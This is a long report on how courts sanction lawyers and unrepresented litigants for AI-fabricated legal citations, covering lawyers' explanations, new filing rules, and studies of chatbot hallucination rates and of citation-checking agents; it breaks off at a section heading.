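For Couvrette, the dismissal may well matter more than any of these sums. Rule 11 doesn't allow a judge to fine a client for their lawyer's legal arguments. But Clarke found unrebutted evidence that Couvrette had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and relied on it in dismissing the claims. In July 2026 Brigandi told the court that he had never used AI. As of 12 June he had not paid the $15,500, and Clarke had ordered him to show cause why he should not be held in contempt. The database records what judges order, which may be more than filers pay.

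### What admitting the error is worth

Judges often write that a lawyer's behaviour after the fabrications were discovered made the penalty worse, as in the Fifth Circuit's *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). Heather Hersh had signed a reply brief in an appeal over sanctions against a colleague. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and asked her to explain how she had checked the brief.

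In her first answer, Hersh did not mention AI and blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". When the judges asked which ones, she named several legal websites and two AI products. The judges checked the case summaries on the websites and found none of the false quotations. Hersh then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe this, and concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and probably part of her first answer too. They fined her $2,500 and added that they would likely have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

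Hersh had little incentive to confess. Honesty could have saved at most $2,500 and avoided some embarrassing passages in a published order.

The stakes were higher in *LNU*, where Mike Singh Sethi filed an asylum brief that cited two non-existent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers did not flag them. Sethi's colleague William Rounds found the errors while preparing for the hearing, and Sethi asked the court to correct two "typographical errors" by substituting *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The real cases are in different volumes from those cited, and neither supports the points in the brief.

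At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI. A few minutes later he conceded that it was "possible". It also emerged that an unlicensed law graduate had written the brief, and that no lawyer at the firm had read the cases it cited.

The Ninth Circuit treated the false citations separately from the false explanations. A lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a document that cites an invented case, whether a chatbot or a person invented it, so denying AI use doesn't help. But a lawyer who learns of an error must immediately tell the court and the other side what kind of error it is and where it came from. Quietly swapping in a real case is not enough. Sethi had done that in another appeal, even after the court ordered him to explain himself in this one.

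The judges said the punishment, including the suspension, was severe because of this "repeated failure of candor". Although the lawyers' clients won the appeal, the judges also fined the two lawyers $2,500 each and required the firm to certify its AI use in every filing for two years. If the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief, the judges wrote, "lesser sanctions may have been warranted".

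The judges inferred, without direct proof, that Sethi and Rounds knew the typing-error story was false, mainly because no plausible typing mistake would turn the real citations into the fake ones. The inference is reasonable, but it means a lawyer who guesses wrongly about the cause of an error can end up looking like a liar, so it is safer to admit not knowing the cause.

Lawyers who are honest about their errors can still face serious penalties. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming judge credited the honesty of the lawyer who had drafted the false filing, but still removed him from the case and fined him $3,000, more than Hersh paid. The judges in *Farris* credited Howe's prompt and candid response, but still denied him his fee and removed him from the case. Courts differ too much for a few orders to show how much an admission reduces the penalty.

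#### Feldman's 100 cases

Feldman tried to answer this with a larger sample, publishing a review in August 2026 of 100 of the most recent resolved American cases in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. He read each case instead of relying on Charlotin's codes. For his stricter analysis, he kept only cases with a meaningful connection to AI, a final outcome, and enough information to judge how the lawyer responded after the problem was discovered.

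Nearly every case with a highly material error ended in a serious consequence. Serious consequences were substantially more common for lawyers who gave misleading explanations, blamed someone else, repeated the misconduct or introduced new errors, and much less common for those who promptly admitted the error. The percentages that would show the size of these differences are behind a paywall.

The pattern fits *Fletcher* and *LNU* and is plausible, but it doesn't prove that confessing reduces the penalty. A lawyer with 20 bad citations has more reason to make excuses than a lawyer with one, and would face a heavier penalty whether or not they confessed. The judge who decides whether an explanation is misleading also chooses the punishment, and a judge who has settled on a harsh one has reason to stress the lawyer's evasions in the written decision.

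The sample may also omit the most successful admissions. If a lawyer reports an error before anyone else notices and the judge accepts a corrected brief, there may be no ruling for Charlotin to list, so the true benefit of admitting an error could be larger than it appears in Feldman's data. Lawyers who lie convincingly are missing too, or are counted as honest, which makes admitting an error look more beneficial than it is. A better test would match cases by court and by the number and type of errors before comparing responses.

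### People without a lawyer

Judges usually fine pro se litigants less than lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes Oscar Brownfield, a wrestling coach and substitute teacher in Oklahoma who sued the school district that employed him. He asked the court to sanction the district's lawyers, but his motion cited fictitious cases. The lawyers asked for $7,000, and the magistrate judge fined him $500. Brownfield had already spent $1,800 on a certificate course about hallucinations and ethical AI.

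New York state judges dealt with false citations or quotations in at least 13 cases over the year to February 2026, six of them involving pro se litigants. They did not impose big fines on those litigants, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

Oregon's fines have also worked differently for pro se litigants. In the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Boersma v. Davenport* (2026), a woman suing Dollar Tree had cited several invented cases. The judges fined her a flat $500, whereas a lawyer would have owed $500 for each invented case. They decided to fine her because an opponent in another appeal had told her about similar errors, and she had corrected them there but not in this appeal. The judges dismissed her appeal for an unrelated reason.

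Access to justice is the main argument for leniency toward people who can't afford a lawyer. They may have only a chatbot for help, and they have no professional training in checking its output. A $500 fine may also hurt them more than a $3,000 fine hurts a law firm. But the opponent has to do the same work to expose an invented case no matter who filed it, and a small fine leaves the opponent with the cost.

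Smaller fines don't always mean milder treatment, because a judge can still end the case. The Oregon Supreme Court ended *Aldridge v. Tussing* after the petitioners acknowledged their fabrications, then filed another document with more of them less than 12 hours later. In a case the court announced alongside it, the filer explained every citation and agreed to pay $500, and the court let him file a corrected version.

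Dismissal also affects the two groups differently. The judges in *Williams* refused to dismiss the appeal because there was no sign that the client had played any part in her lawyer's mistake. People without lawyers write their own filings, so they can't use that argument.

### Do the penalties deter anyone?

Some judges think earlier penalties were too small. The judge in *Johnson* wrote that reprimands and modest fines had not worked, so she turned to disqualification. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, in March 2026, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each because "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". The two had also refused to answer the court's questions and had disciplinary records, so deterrence wasn't the only reason for the amount.

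Rodriguez makes this argument in a scholarly review of Rule 11 rulings, where he found fines on individual lawyers of $250 to $7,500. He thinks these are too low and too inconsistent to outweigh the money a lawyer can save by not checking citations. He would let judges punish invented legal authority without finding bad faith, deny filers the 21-day period to withdraw it, and make it easier to compensate opponents.

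Small fines might not deter lawyers from filing unchecked briefs. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours at $350 an hour, roughly the average rate in the *Williams* bill, for a total of $1,050. Suppose also that one unchecked brief in five contains a false citation and that courts punish half of those. With a fine of $3,000, skipping the check costs $300 on average. The fine would have to exceed $10,500 before checking became cheaper. The two probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out the lawyer's reputation, which may be worth far more than any fine.

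The opposing argument is that many filers never weigh the risk of a fine. Schwartz, in *Mata*, thought ChatGPT was a search engine, and Howe was new to CoCounsel. A larger fine can't deter someone who doesn't know they are taking a risk. Liu and colleagues at Princeton also point out that pro se litigants lack access to commercial legal databases, which a larger fine wouldn't change. On this view, courts would prevent more errors by making citations easier to check.

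But ignorance is becoming a weaker excuse. The Fifth Circuit wrote that lawyers can no longer plead it, if they ever could. Penalties may also work by spreading the news that chatbots invent cases. If so, publicity would matter more than the amount. Judge Castel's $5,000 penalty in *Mata* was small, but it is probably the best known.

Some filers offended again after a first penalty or warning. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado federal court fined the lead lawyer and his firm $3,000 in July 2025 and another $5,000 in May 2026 for a new false citation. Hersh was sanctioned in June 2025 for reckless conduct in a different case, with a hint that the next sanction would be monetary. These examples don't show how often filers reoffend, because a lawyer who paid a fine and then checked every later citation would appear in the database only once.

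#### Why the rising count can't settle it

People who think the penalties have failed usually point to the growing number of cases, as Rodriguez and the Fifth Circuit do. In April 2026, less than five months after introducing the price list, Chief Judge Erin Lagesen of the Oregon Court of Appeals, who wrote *Ringo*, reported "a rapidly escalating number of filings" with fabricated law.

The number of bad filings depends on how many people use AI as well as on how careful they are. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 2% contain false citations. The next year they file 40,000 and 1% do. The number of bad briefs doubles from 200 to 400, even though the error rate has halved. A rising count therefore can't show whether fines deter lawyers, because growing AI use could raise it whether or not the fines work.

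A fall would be just as hard to interpret. Better AI models could produce one without any change in how people check their work.

Penalties can even increase the number of recorded cases by encouraging lawyers to look for fabrications. A lawyer who expects the other side to pay for the work has a reason to check that side's citations. The California court in *Noland* strengthened that incentive when it refused fees to opposing lawyers who had not noticed the fabricated citations. A court that awards fees generously could therefore record more cases than a more lenient court, even if it receives fewer false citations.

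#### A comparison that could settle it

Oregon's schedule of fines offers a decent natural experiment because it has a clear starting date. Researchers could randomly sample appeal briefs filed in the year before *Ringo* and the year after, both in Oregon and in a similar state with no such schedule. They would check every citation in each brief, whether or not a court had noticed a problem, and analyse lawyers and pro se litigants separately.

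Suppose that 4% of Oregon's briefs contained a false citation both before and after the price list took effect, while the other state's share rose from 4% to 6%. Comparing the two states would suggest that the price list had prevented about a third of the errors, an effect that Oregon's figures alone would not show. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, the researchers would need roughly 3,400 briefs from each state in each period, or more than 13,000 in total, so software would have to do most of the checking.

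The result would still need careful interpretation. Oregon's judges may have acted because their problem was already growing faster than elsewhere, and lawyers across the border can read *Ringo* too, which would make the schedule of fines look less effective than it is. The federal court in Oregon would be a particularly bad comparison because Clarke adopted the same fines within days.

Federal trial courts may be the best place to study whether a fine changes the behaviour of the person who pays it, because many of them assign cases to judges largely at random. If some judges in a district usually fine lawyers for false citations and others usually warn them, researchers could compare how many false citations appear in the two groups of lawyers' later filings. With 587 lawyer entries spread across the country, few districts would have enough cases, so researchers would have to pool many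 districts and compare judges only with others in the same district.

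## Why filers did not check, and what courts now require

Whether fines can deter filers depends partly on why they didn't check their citations. Many have had to explain themselves in writing, and *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (September 2025), from the technology news site 404 Media, collects some of their answers. The reporters started with Charlotin's database and pulled court records from dozens of cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. They also contacted sanctioned lawyers, but few replied.

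The lawyers blamed short deadlines, vertigo, a death in the family, malware and an internet outage. One in Texas gave the court a $480 invoice for computer repairs. They most often blamed their assistants. The article doesn't show how common each reason is, because the reporters picked 18 examples and looked only at lawyers who offered an explanation.

Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) mostly reports judges' views. It draws on 17 interviews from November and December 2025, nine of them with judges or judicial officers. Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw and CoCounsel, the product in *Farris*, and three of the interviewees work for the company. The report's advice to choose professional legal AI over a free chatbot therefore also promotes the company's own products, though the judges had no such commercial interest.

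### The reasons filers gave

Some lawyers said they hadn't known that chatbots invent cases. The lawyer in *Noland* told the California court this in 2025, and a South Carolina lawyer who had used Microsoft Copilot admitted to haste and "a naïve understanding of the technology". In February 2026, more than two and a half years after *Mata*, Louisiana lawyer John Walker told a federal court that he was new to these tools and hadn't realized ChatGPT might fabricate citations (Law360, *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu*, 2026). Scott Schlegel, a judge on the American Bar Association's AI task force, said in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* that too many lawyers still don't understand the technology's limits.

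Others said they ran out of time. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief. In May 2026 Jason Greaves, who represented a former Homeland Security official, blamed "tight time constraints" for false quotations in a motion he had drafted with Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). AFP also reports that Charlotin's database shows time pressure making the problem worse. But the database has no field for filers' reasons, so that claim can only come from reading individual rulings.

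In at least seven of 404 Media's 18 examples, someone other than the signing lawyer had drafted the filing or supplied the false citations. A Florida lawyer was handling an appeal for free and had little experience of appeals, so he hired a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief. He read the draft but none of the cases it cited, and said he didn't realise it contained AI-generated text. A Hawaii lawyer had hired another attorney by the day and wasn't sure whether that person had used AI. Lawyers who sign other people's work may not know there is any AI output to check.

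Trust in a legal brand can also lead filers to skip checking. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had used Westlaw for 20 years before switching to Lexis and its AI product. He ignored the AI's warning to double-check citations because he had "never had a problem" with it. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

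Lack of access to a paid database only partly explains why lawyers did not check their filings. It contributed in *Mata*, but the Washington lawyer had Lexis and Howe had CoCounsel. It explains much better why people without a lawyer did not check. Charlotin told Thomson Reuters that in three years such litigants will still be asking free chatbots to write briefs, "and you cannot prevent that".

### Two corrections that failed

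Some lawyers filed false material after someone had pointed out the errors, so ignorance of hallucinations can't explain those filings. In *Brooks v. Lowe's Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana, a lawyer named Wilkins had Claude write a brief. He gave the draft to a law clerk, whose check found invented quotations.

Wilkins then told Claude which quotations were wrong and asked it to correct them. Claude produced more false ones, and Wilkins filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented. On 18 May 2026 he fined Wilkins $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) prints much of the order, in which Edwards praises Wilkins's honesty but calls his trust in Claude "difficult to fathom".

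Asking the same tool for a correction was unlikely to work, because a model without the text of the decision writes the replacement quotation the same way it wrote the first one. Wilkins needed to give Claude the decisions or open them himself, and either way someone still had to compare the result with the source.

The other failed correction came from Richard Rollo, who taught his colleagues about AI and chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware law firm. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo was running a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, a search tool the firm hadn't approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and Rollo filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

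The judge, Lori Will, set out the next steps in an order of 1 July 2026 in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 January | Rollo's side files the brief |
| 27 January | The opponents point out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions |
| 28 January | Rollo's side admits using AI, blames an oversight in the paralegal's review, and files a corrected brief |
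| After the correction | The opponents report that false descriptions remain, and that another set of papers has similar problems |
| 29 January | Rollo's side insists that the cited cases "are real" and "support the arguments advanced" |

The corrected brief dropped the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) nearly always share the financial interests of the organisations they serve. *Perconti* does not contain that idea and is about using company money for personal benefit.

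This edit made the brief harder to check, because a text search can expose a false quotation but not a false paraphrase. Rollo's side also complained that the opponents should have raised the errors privately first. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer gives a court false citations.

On 13 November, according to Brinsa, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. Will saw no point in ordering Rollo to take a course, because he had already taken several and led the firm's training.

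### How far to trust the explanations

Lawyers gave these accounts while facing punishment, and some accounts proved false when a judge checked them. In *Nora v. M & A Transport, Inc.*, Laci Hamilton, one of the 18 lawyers covered by 404 Media, told the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana that three false citations had come from Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted research product. The judge asked for her research history, which did not contain them. Hamilton then said that another lawyer at her firm had emailed her the citations. Under oath, she agreed that Westlaw had not generated them. She had "assumed" it was the source because she did all her research there, and she hadn't looked at her history before blaming it. The judge fined her $1,000 and found that misrepresenting the origin of the citations was a separate violation of Rule 11.

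At least two lawyers said they had filed a draft by mistake. WYSU (2026) reports that one denied using AI and said he had uploaded the wrong version from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices didn't believe him and referred him for discipline. The other, a federal prosecutor, gave the same excuse to hide his use of AI, according to a Justice Department misconduct finding that Brinsa describes.

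In *Withers*, the Mississippi case where both sides filed false citations, the lawyer Kathryn Young Williams first said her firm's AI software was designed to work only in Texas, then said it also covered Mississippi, according to the Mississippi Free Press. The judge wrote that she had "attempted to deflect".

Claims of ignorance about hallucinations deserve the most suspicion, because they make a lawyer look careless rather than reckless and are nearly impossible to disprove. Wilkins's account is easier to believe because it made his filing look worse. He told the judge that his own clerk had warned him.

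Blaming an assistant doesn't work as a legal defence, since Will and other judges treat the duty to check as one that a lawyer can't delegate, but it does spread the embarrassment. Lawyers also have a reason to sound frank, because some judges are more lenient with those who do. In August 2026, the federal judge Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer after he described filing unreviewed AI-drafted arguments.

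Even a frank account covers only what the lawyer knows and chooses to include. In *Brooks*, Lowe's told the court that the problem went beyond one brief and that Wilkins's whole firm had an "unchecked habit" of misquoting and misstating law, according to Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing 'Systemic Issues'* (2026). This accusation comes from an opponent, but it can be checked against the firm's other filings.

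The best evidence of why a filer did not check comes from records made before anyone complained, such as chat transcripts, research histories and emails. Will asked Rollo for a timeline of how he had used the tool, including who typed the prompts and how the output got into the brief. If courts routinely asked for this information, the causes would be much clearer.

### What research on automation adds

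Psychologists were studying how people use automated advice long before ChatGPT, mostly in aviation and similar work. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and some followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that over-reliance affects experts as well as novices. People monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and training doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance.

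Several of the lawyers' accounts fit the pattern of over-reliance on automation quite well. The Washington lawyer stopped checking after a run of good results, others had competing deadlines, and Rollo's training didn't protect him. But the pattern gives little support to the claim that ignorance was the main cause, because people over-rely on automation even when they know it makes mistakes. If lawyers behave the same way, more warnings about hallucinations will help less than courts hope.

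The participants watching instruments had to react within a short task, whereas a lawyer checking a brief can usually set aside an hour to read the cases. The experiments make over-reliance a plausible explanation for lawyers' errors but don't measure how many of those errors it caused.

Thomson Reuters suggests another reason human review fails. AI makes mistakes that no junior lawyer would, such as adding a fourth element to a legal claim that has only three. A senior lawyer who reviews AI output like a junior's draft will look for the wrong errors. The company gives no data for this, but it could help explain how a careful reviewer can still miss an absurd error in a brief.

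The same report claims that lawyers in these cases would probably have been careless with any tool. If so, AI mostly exposed existing bad habits. Someone could test this by checking whether briefs the same lawyers filed before late 2022 contain an unusual number of misquotations.

### What courts now require

Most of the legal experts in the Thomson Reuters interviews saw no need for sweeping new rules, because lawyers already have to check what they sign. The Fifth Circuit had reached the same conclusion. After *Mata*, it proposed that every filer certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Many of the 13 comments it received argued that existing rules already covered the problem. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

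In *Fletcher*, the same court still considered its existing rules good enough, even though it thought the problem was getting worse. Those rules let the court sanction Hersh without trouble, but the court's position is weaker if the rules are meant to make filers check before they file.

Several other courts have adopted more specific requirements. From 2027, the federal appeals court in Denver will require a certificate that a human has checked the filing. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library.

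Texas and California were still considering new duties for filers in October 2026, according to Demir. The Texas proposal would have anyone who signs a filing represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed changing its rule on honesty towards courts to require lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. California already requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinations, but that duty does not apply to filers.

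The requirements address different causes, and each leaves a gap.

| Requirement | Cause it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Not knowing that AI output needs checking | The signer may not know that a colleague used AI |
| Certify that a human checked | Haste, trust in the tool | The human may have checked badly |
| Certify that the authorities are real and accurate | Reliance on colleagues or a legal brand | People can sign without reading |
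| Link to every authority | Reliance on citations nobody has looked up | A working link can lead to a case that doesn't support the point |
| Attach copies | Reliance on summaries; the opponent's lack of database access | Someone still has to read them |

Disclosure would have done little in the cases where an assistant used AI without the signer's knowledge. It also becomes less informative as AI spreads. Lawyers in Michigan told their court that all the major research tools now include AI, so an honest disclosure could soon appear on nearly every brief. Some orders therefore combine disclosure with certification. An order in *An v. Archblock*, a 2025 Delaware case also before Will, required filers to identify the sections AI had created and confirm that a human had reviewed the filing, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

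The wording of a certificate matters. Rollo could perhaps have honestly signed the Fifth Circuit's version for his original brief, since two people had checked its citations. Florida's wording is stricter because it covers the authorities themselves, but a lawyer might argue that a real case with a correct volume and page number is "accurately cited" even if the brief misdescribes it. The Texas proposal mentions holdings, so it fits the *Leiske* problem best. In *Brooks*, Wilkins would have had to either check the final version or lie if any certificate had clearly covered it.

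Judges can easily test a link, because an invented case has no page of its own. Copies take more work but help opponents who can't afford a database. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), from the legal technology newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, reports Shay Elbaum's proposal to require copies of unpublished cases. Covering only unpublished cases reduces paperwork but misses many fakes. Only one of Hamilton's three false citations used a database number instead of a printed volume, and *Varghese* would have been exempt because its citation pointed to the Federal Reporter. Copies can also be fake. When Castel demanded them in *Mata*, he received text from ChatGPT.

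Some law firms have adopted stricter rules of their own after an error. One now requires a PDF of the underlying opinion for every quotation, according to Langham (2026). The Texas lawyer in 404 Media's collection makes his staff print each case and mark the passage they rely on. Marking the passage seems the most useful step because someone has to look for the words that support the claim, and doing so would have exposed *Perconti* at once.

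These requirements do not give rushed lawyers more time or people without lawyers better research tools. Supplying copies and links could be a burden for those without lawyers, although free sites such as CourtListener and Google Scholar carry many decisions.

Evidence that any such rule has reduced errors is very hard to find. Pfefferkorn noted in 2025 that the problem persisted despite judges' standing orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses, but there might have been more errors without them. Researchers could test Florida's amendment, like Oregon's fines, by auditing briefs filed before and after it took effect.

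## Experiments on how often AI tools invent authority and whether software catches it

Rules that make filers check their citations would matter less if AI tools stopped inventing cases. Liu and colleagues tested whether newer versions of ChatGPT invent fewer cases by comparing eight models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so the results are most relevant to people who ask a free chatbot legal questions.

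The researchers wrote their 92 drafting requests by working backwards from real filings that contained AI hallucinations. One asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman pay her court fees. It lists her arguments, including that she can't freely spend the money in a joint bank account, and tells the model to cite relevant cases.

The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, or about 11 per document, which the researchers checked using Westlaw and the free site CourtListener. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But the 1.23% figure isn't very precise, because each model produced only roughly a thousand citations, and about a dozen of that model's were false.

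The researchers counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page. For example, one citation placed *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, which is the location of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They did not count invented quotations or false descriptions of real cases. Howe's brief in *Farris*, which misquoted and misstated real authorities, would have scored zero errors on this test. The rates are therefore a lower bound on the share of citations with any error.

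These rates may still be higher than those for ordinary legal work, because the requests came from disputes in which an AI tool had already failed. Some of those disputes probably involve points of law that few real cases address.

Liu and colleagues tested only one company's free models, and the newest is now a year old. That is too little evidence to support their conclusion that the problem will not correct itself as models improve.

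### What the rates mean for a whole brief

Even a small error rate per citation can leave many briefs with at least one false citation. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each with the same chance *p* of being false, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are real is (1 − *p*)^20, so the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. The table gives this chance for three lengths of brief.

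| False-citation rate | 10 citations | 20 citations | 40 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (best mid-2024 model) | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 49% | 74% | 93% |
| 25% (early models) | 94% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |

Length matters because the newer models also put more citations into each document. A model could halve its error rate per citation and still produce as many briefs containing errors if it cited twice as many cases.

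The errors probably aren't independent, though. A tool may invent several cases when asked about an obscure point, as in *Mata*, and none when asked about a familiar one. At a rate of 6.57%, a 20-citation brief contains 1.3 false citations on average. If every brief with false citations had four of them, about a third of briefs would contain false citations, instead of 74%.

### Flagship models

No published test seems to have measured how often the flagship models of late 2026 invent American cases when they draft a brief. The nearest one, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), concerns Thai statutes. The researchers gave 33 models 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. In one version, the models had no search tool and had to cite statute sections from memory. The researchers then checked whether each cited section existed, leaving out references they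 couldn't confirm or rule out using their collection of Thai law.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. The worst model, the small Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53% of the sections it cited. All of these models are recent, so the choice of model matters a great deal, and someone using a small or free one can't assume that the flagship results apply.

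A model that guesses is also more likely to cite a real statute section than a real case. If it names a real legal code and guesses a section number, that section will often exist, but a guessed volume and page will almost never match the case name beside them. The errors in the Thai test fit this explanation, since 82% of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist and only 18% gave a nonexistent section of a real law. The results are good evidence that the best models rarely invent statutes, but weaker evidence that they rarely invent cases.

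*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 models on 413 expert-written questions in American legal research, with access to web and case-law search. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% fully correctly. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. An answer failed if it missed a single required point or if its cited authorities did not check out, so the remaining 57% does not measure how often the model invented cases.

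*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) found much worse performance when 21 models had to supply particular citations without searching. Even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 at finding or completing a citation. On the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave a specific but misleading answer more than 94% of the time.

The gap between 94% and the 6.57% for GPT-5.1 comes largely from the task. Models in Liu's experiment could cite any cases they knew well, but Chen's models had to produce a particular case, and naming a different real one could count as an error. A filer's request for a precedent on one narrow point is closer to Chen's task, which may be why a chatbot that usually cites real cases can still fail badly on a single request.

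### Research products made for lawyers

Varun Magesh and colleagues reported that among legal research products, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of queries and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls the reduction a substantial improvement, but points out that the companies had not precisely defined "hallucination." The tests were run in May 2024, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), so the results are for systems that are two and a half years old.

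A product can also keep its hallucination rate down by declining to answer. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, and Westlaw's product answered 42% accurately. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, which is frustrating for a lawyer but much safer than an invented precedent.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the ones for ChatGPT. Magesh's team measured errors per query, so one false statement could make a whole answer count as an error. If each answer made five independent claims, each with a 3.7% chance of being false, about 17% of answers would contain an error. The team also counted false descriptions of real cases, which Liu's experiment left out. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) blurs this difference by stating that legal AI systems "generate false citations in 17–33% of responses", although many of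 the errors involved real cases.

An earlier experiment by Matthew Dahl and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. According to Stanford HAI, they put more than 200,000 queries to each of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, and Llama 2 hallucinated on 88% of them.

### How software checks a citation

Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short texts to test whether software could catch AI tools' mistakes before a judge does. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs that predate ChatGPT and put errors into half of them. The other 300 texts were AI-written descriptions of cases from Dahl's study. The researchers checked these descriptions in Westlaw and found only 42 accurate.

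They then ran models as agents, which could take a series of actions instead of answering at once. The agent listed the citations, quotations and legal claims in the excerpt and marked each one correct, false or pending. It looked up a citation in CourtListener, opened the opinion, searched the text for the quotation and updated its list. It could also search the web, and it had to stop after 30 steps.

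The table gives the recall of two systems, which is the share of real errors each flagged. The second system is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, which ran under a similar limit.

| Type of error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation that leads nowhere | Cited a made-up series of law reports | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and location belong to different cases | Swapped in another real case's name or location | 100% | 83.8% |
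| Wrong page in the right case | Changed the page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| False quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| False description of a case | Altered the legal point, or used an AI-written description | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Without the search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. Searching helps a lot, as one would expect when the task is to check whether a document exists.

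The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the made-up citations used reporter series that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Real hallucinations usually name a real series, as *Varghese* did with the Federal Reporter, so a checker has to work out whether the case is invented or just missing from the database. The false quotations were probably harder to catch than typical hallucinated ones, because changing "falls within" to "resides within" is a much subtler error than inventing a whole passage.

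Page numbers are hard to check mainly because free databases often lack them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A wrong page number is also the least harmful error on the list, and excluding that category would put Claude Code's recall at roughly 74%.

### Too many false alarms

Recall is only half of what a law clerk needs to know. The other half is precision, the share of a checker's flags that are real errors. Researchers often combine the two into a single score called F1:

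F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 had a precision of 40.8%, a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%. Claude Code had a higher precision (76.1%) and a higher F1 (68.8%).

For every 100 real errors, the GPT-5 agent would catch 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would catch 63 and raise about 20. A lawyer checking their own brief might prefer GPT-5, since a false alarm only means an extra lookup. A clerk screening every filing in a busy court would probably prefer Claude Code. The clerk would have to treat each flag as a reason to look up the cited case, not as proof against the filer.

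Precision would be worse in a real courthouse, because about a quarter of the citations in the test set contained errors, far more than one would expect in ordinary filings. The published figures work out to roughly four false alarms for every ten correct citations with GPT-5, and fewer than one with Claude Code. If a clerk screened 1,000 citations, ten of them wrong, and false alarms stayed as frequent as in the test, GPT-5 would catch eight errors and raise about 400 false alarms, while Claude Code would catch six and raise about 60. About 98% of GPT-5's flags would then be wrong, and a clerk would soon learn to ignore them. This calculation is rough because one citation can contain several things to flag.

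#### Missing cases

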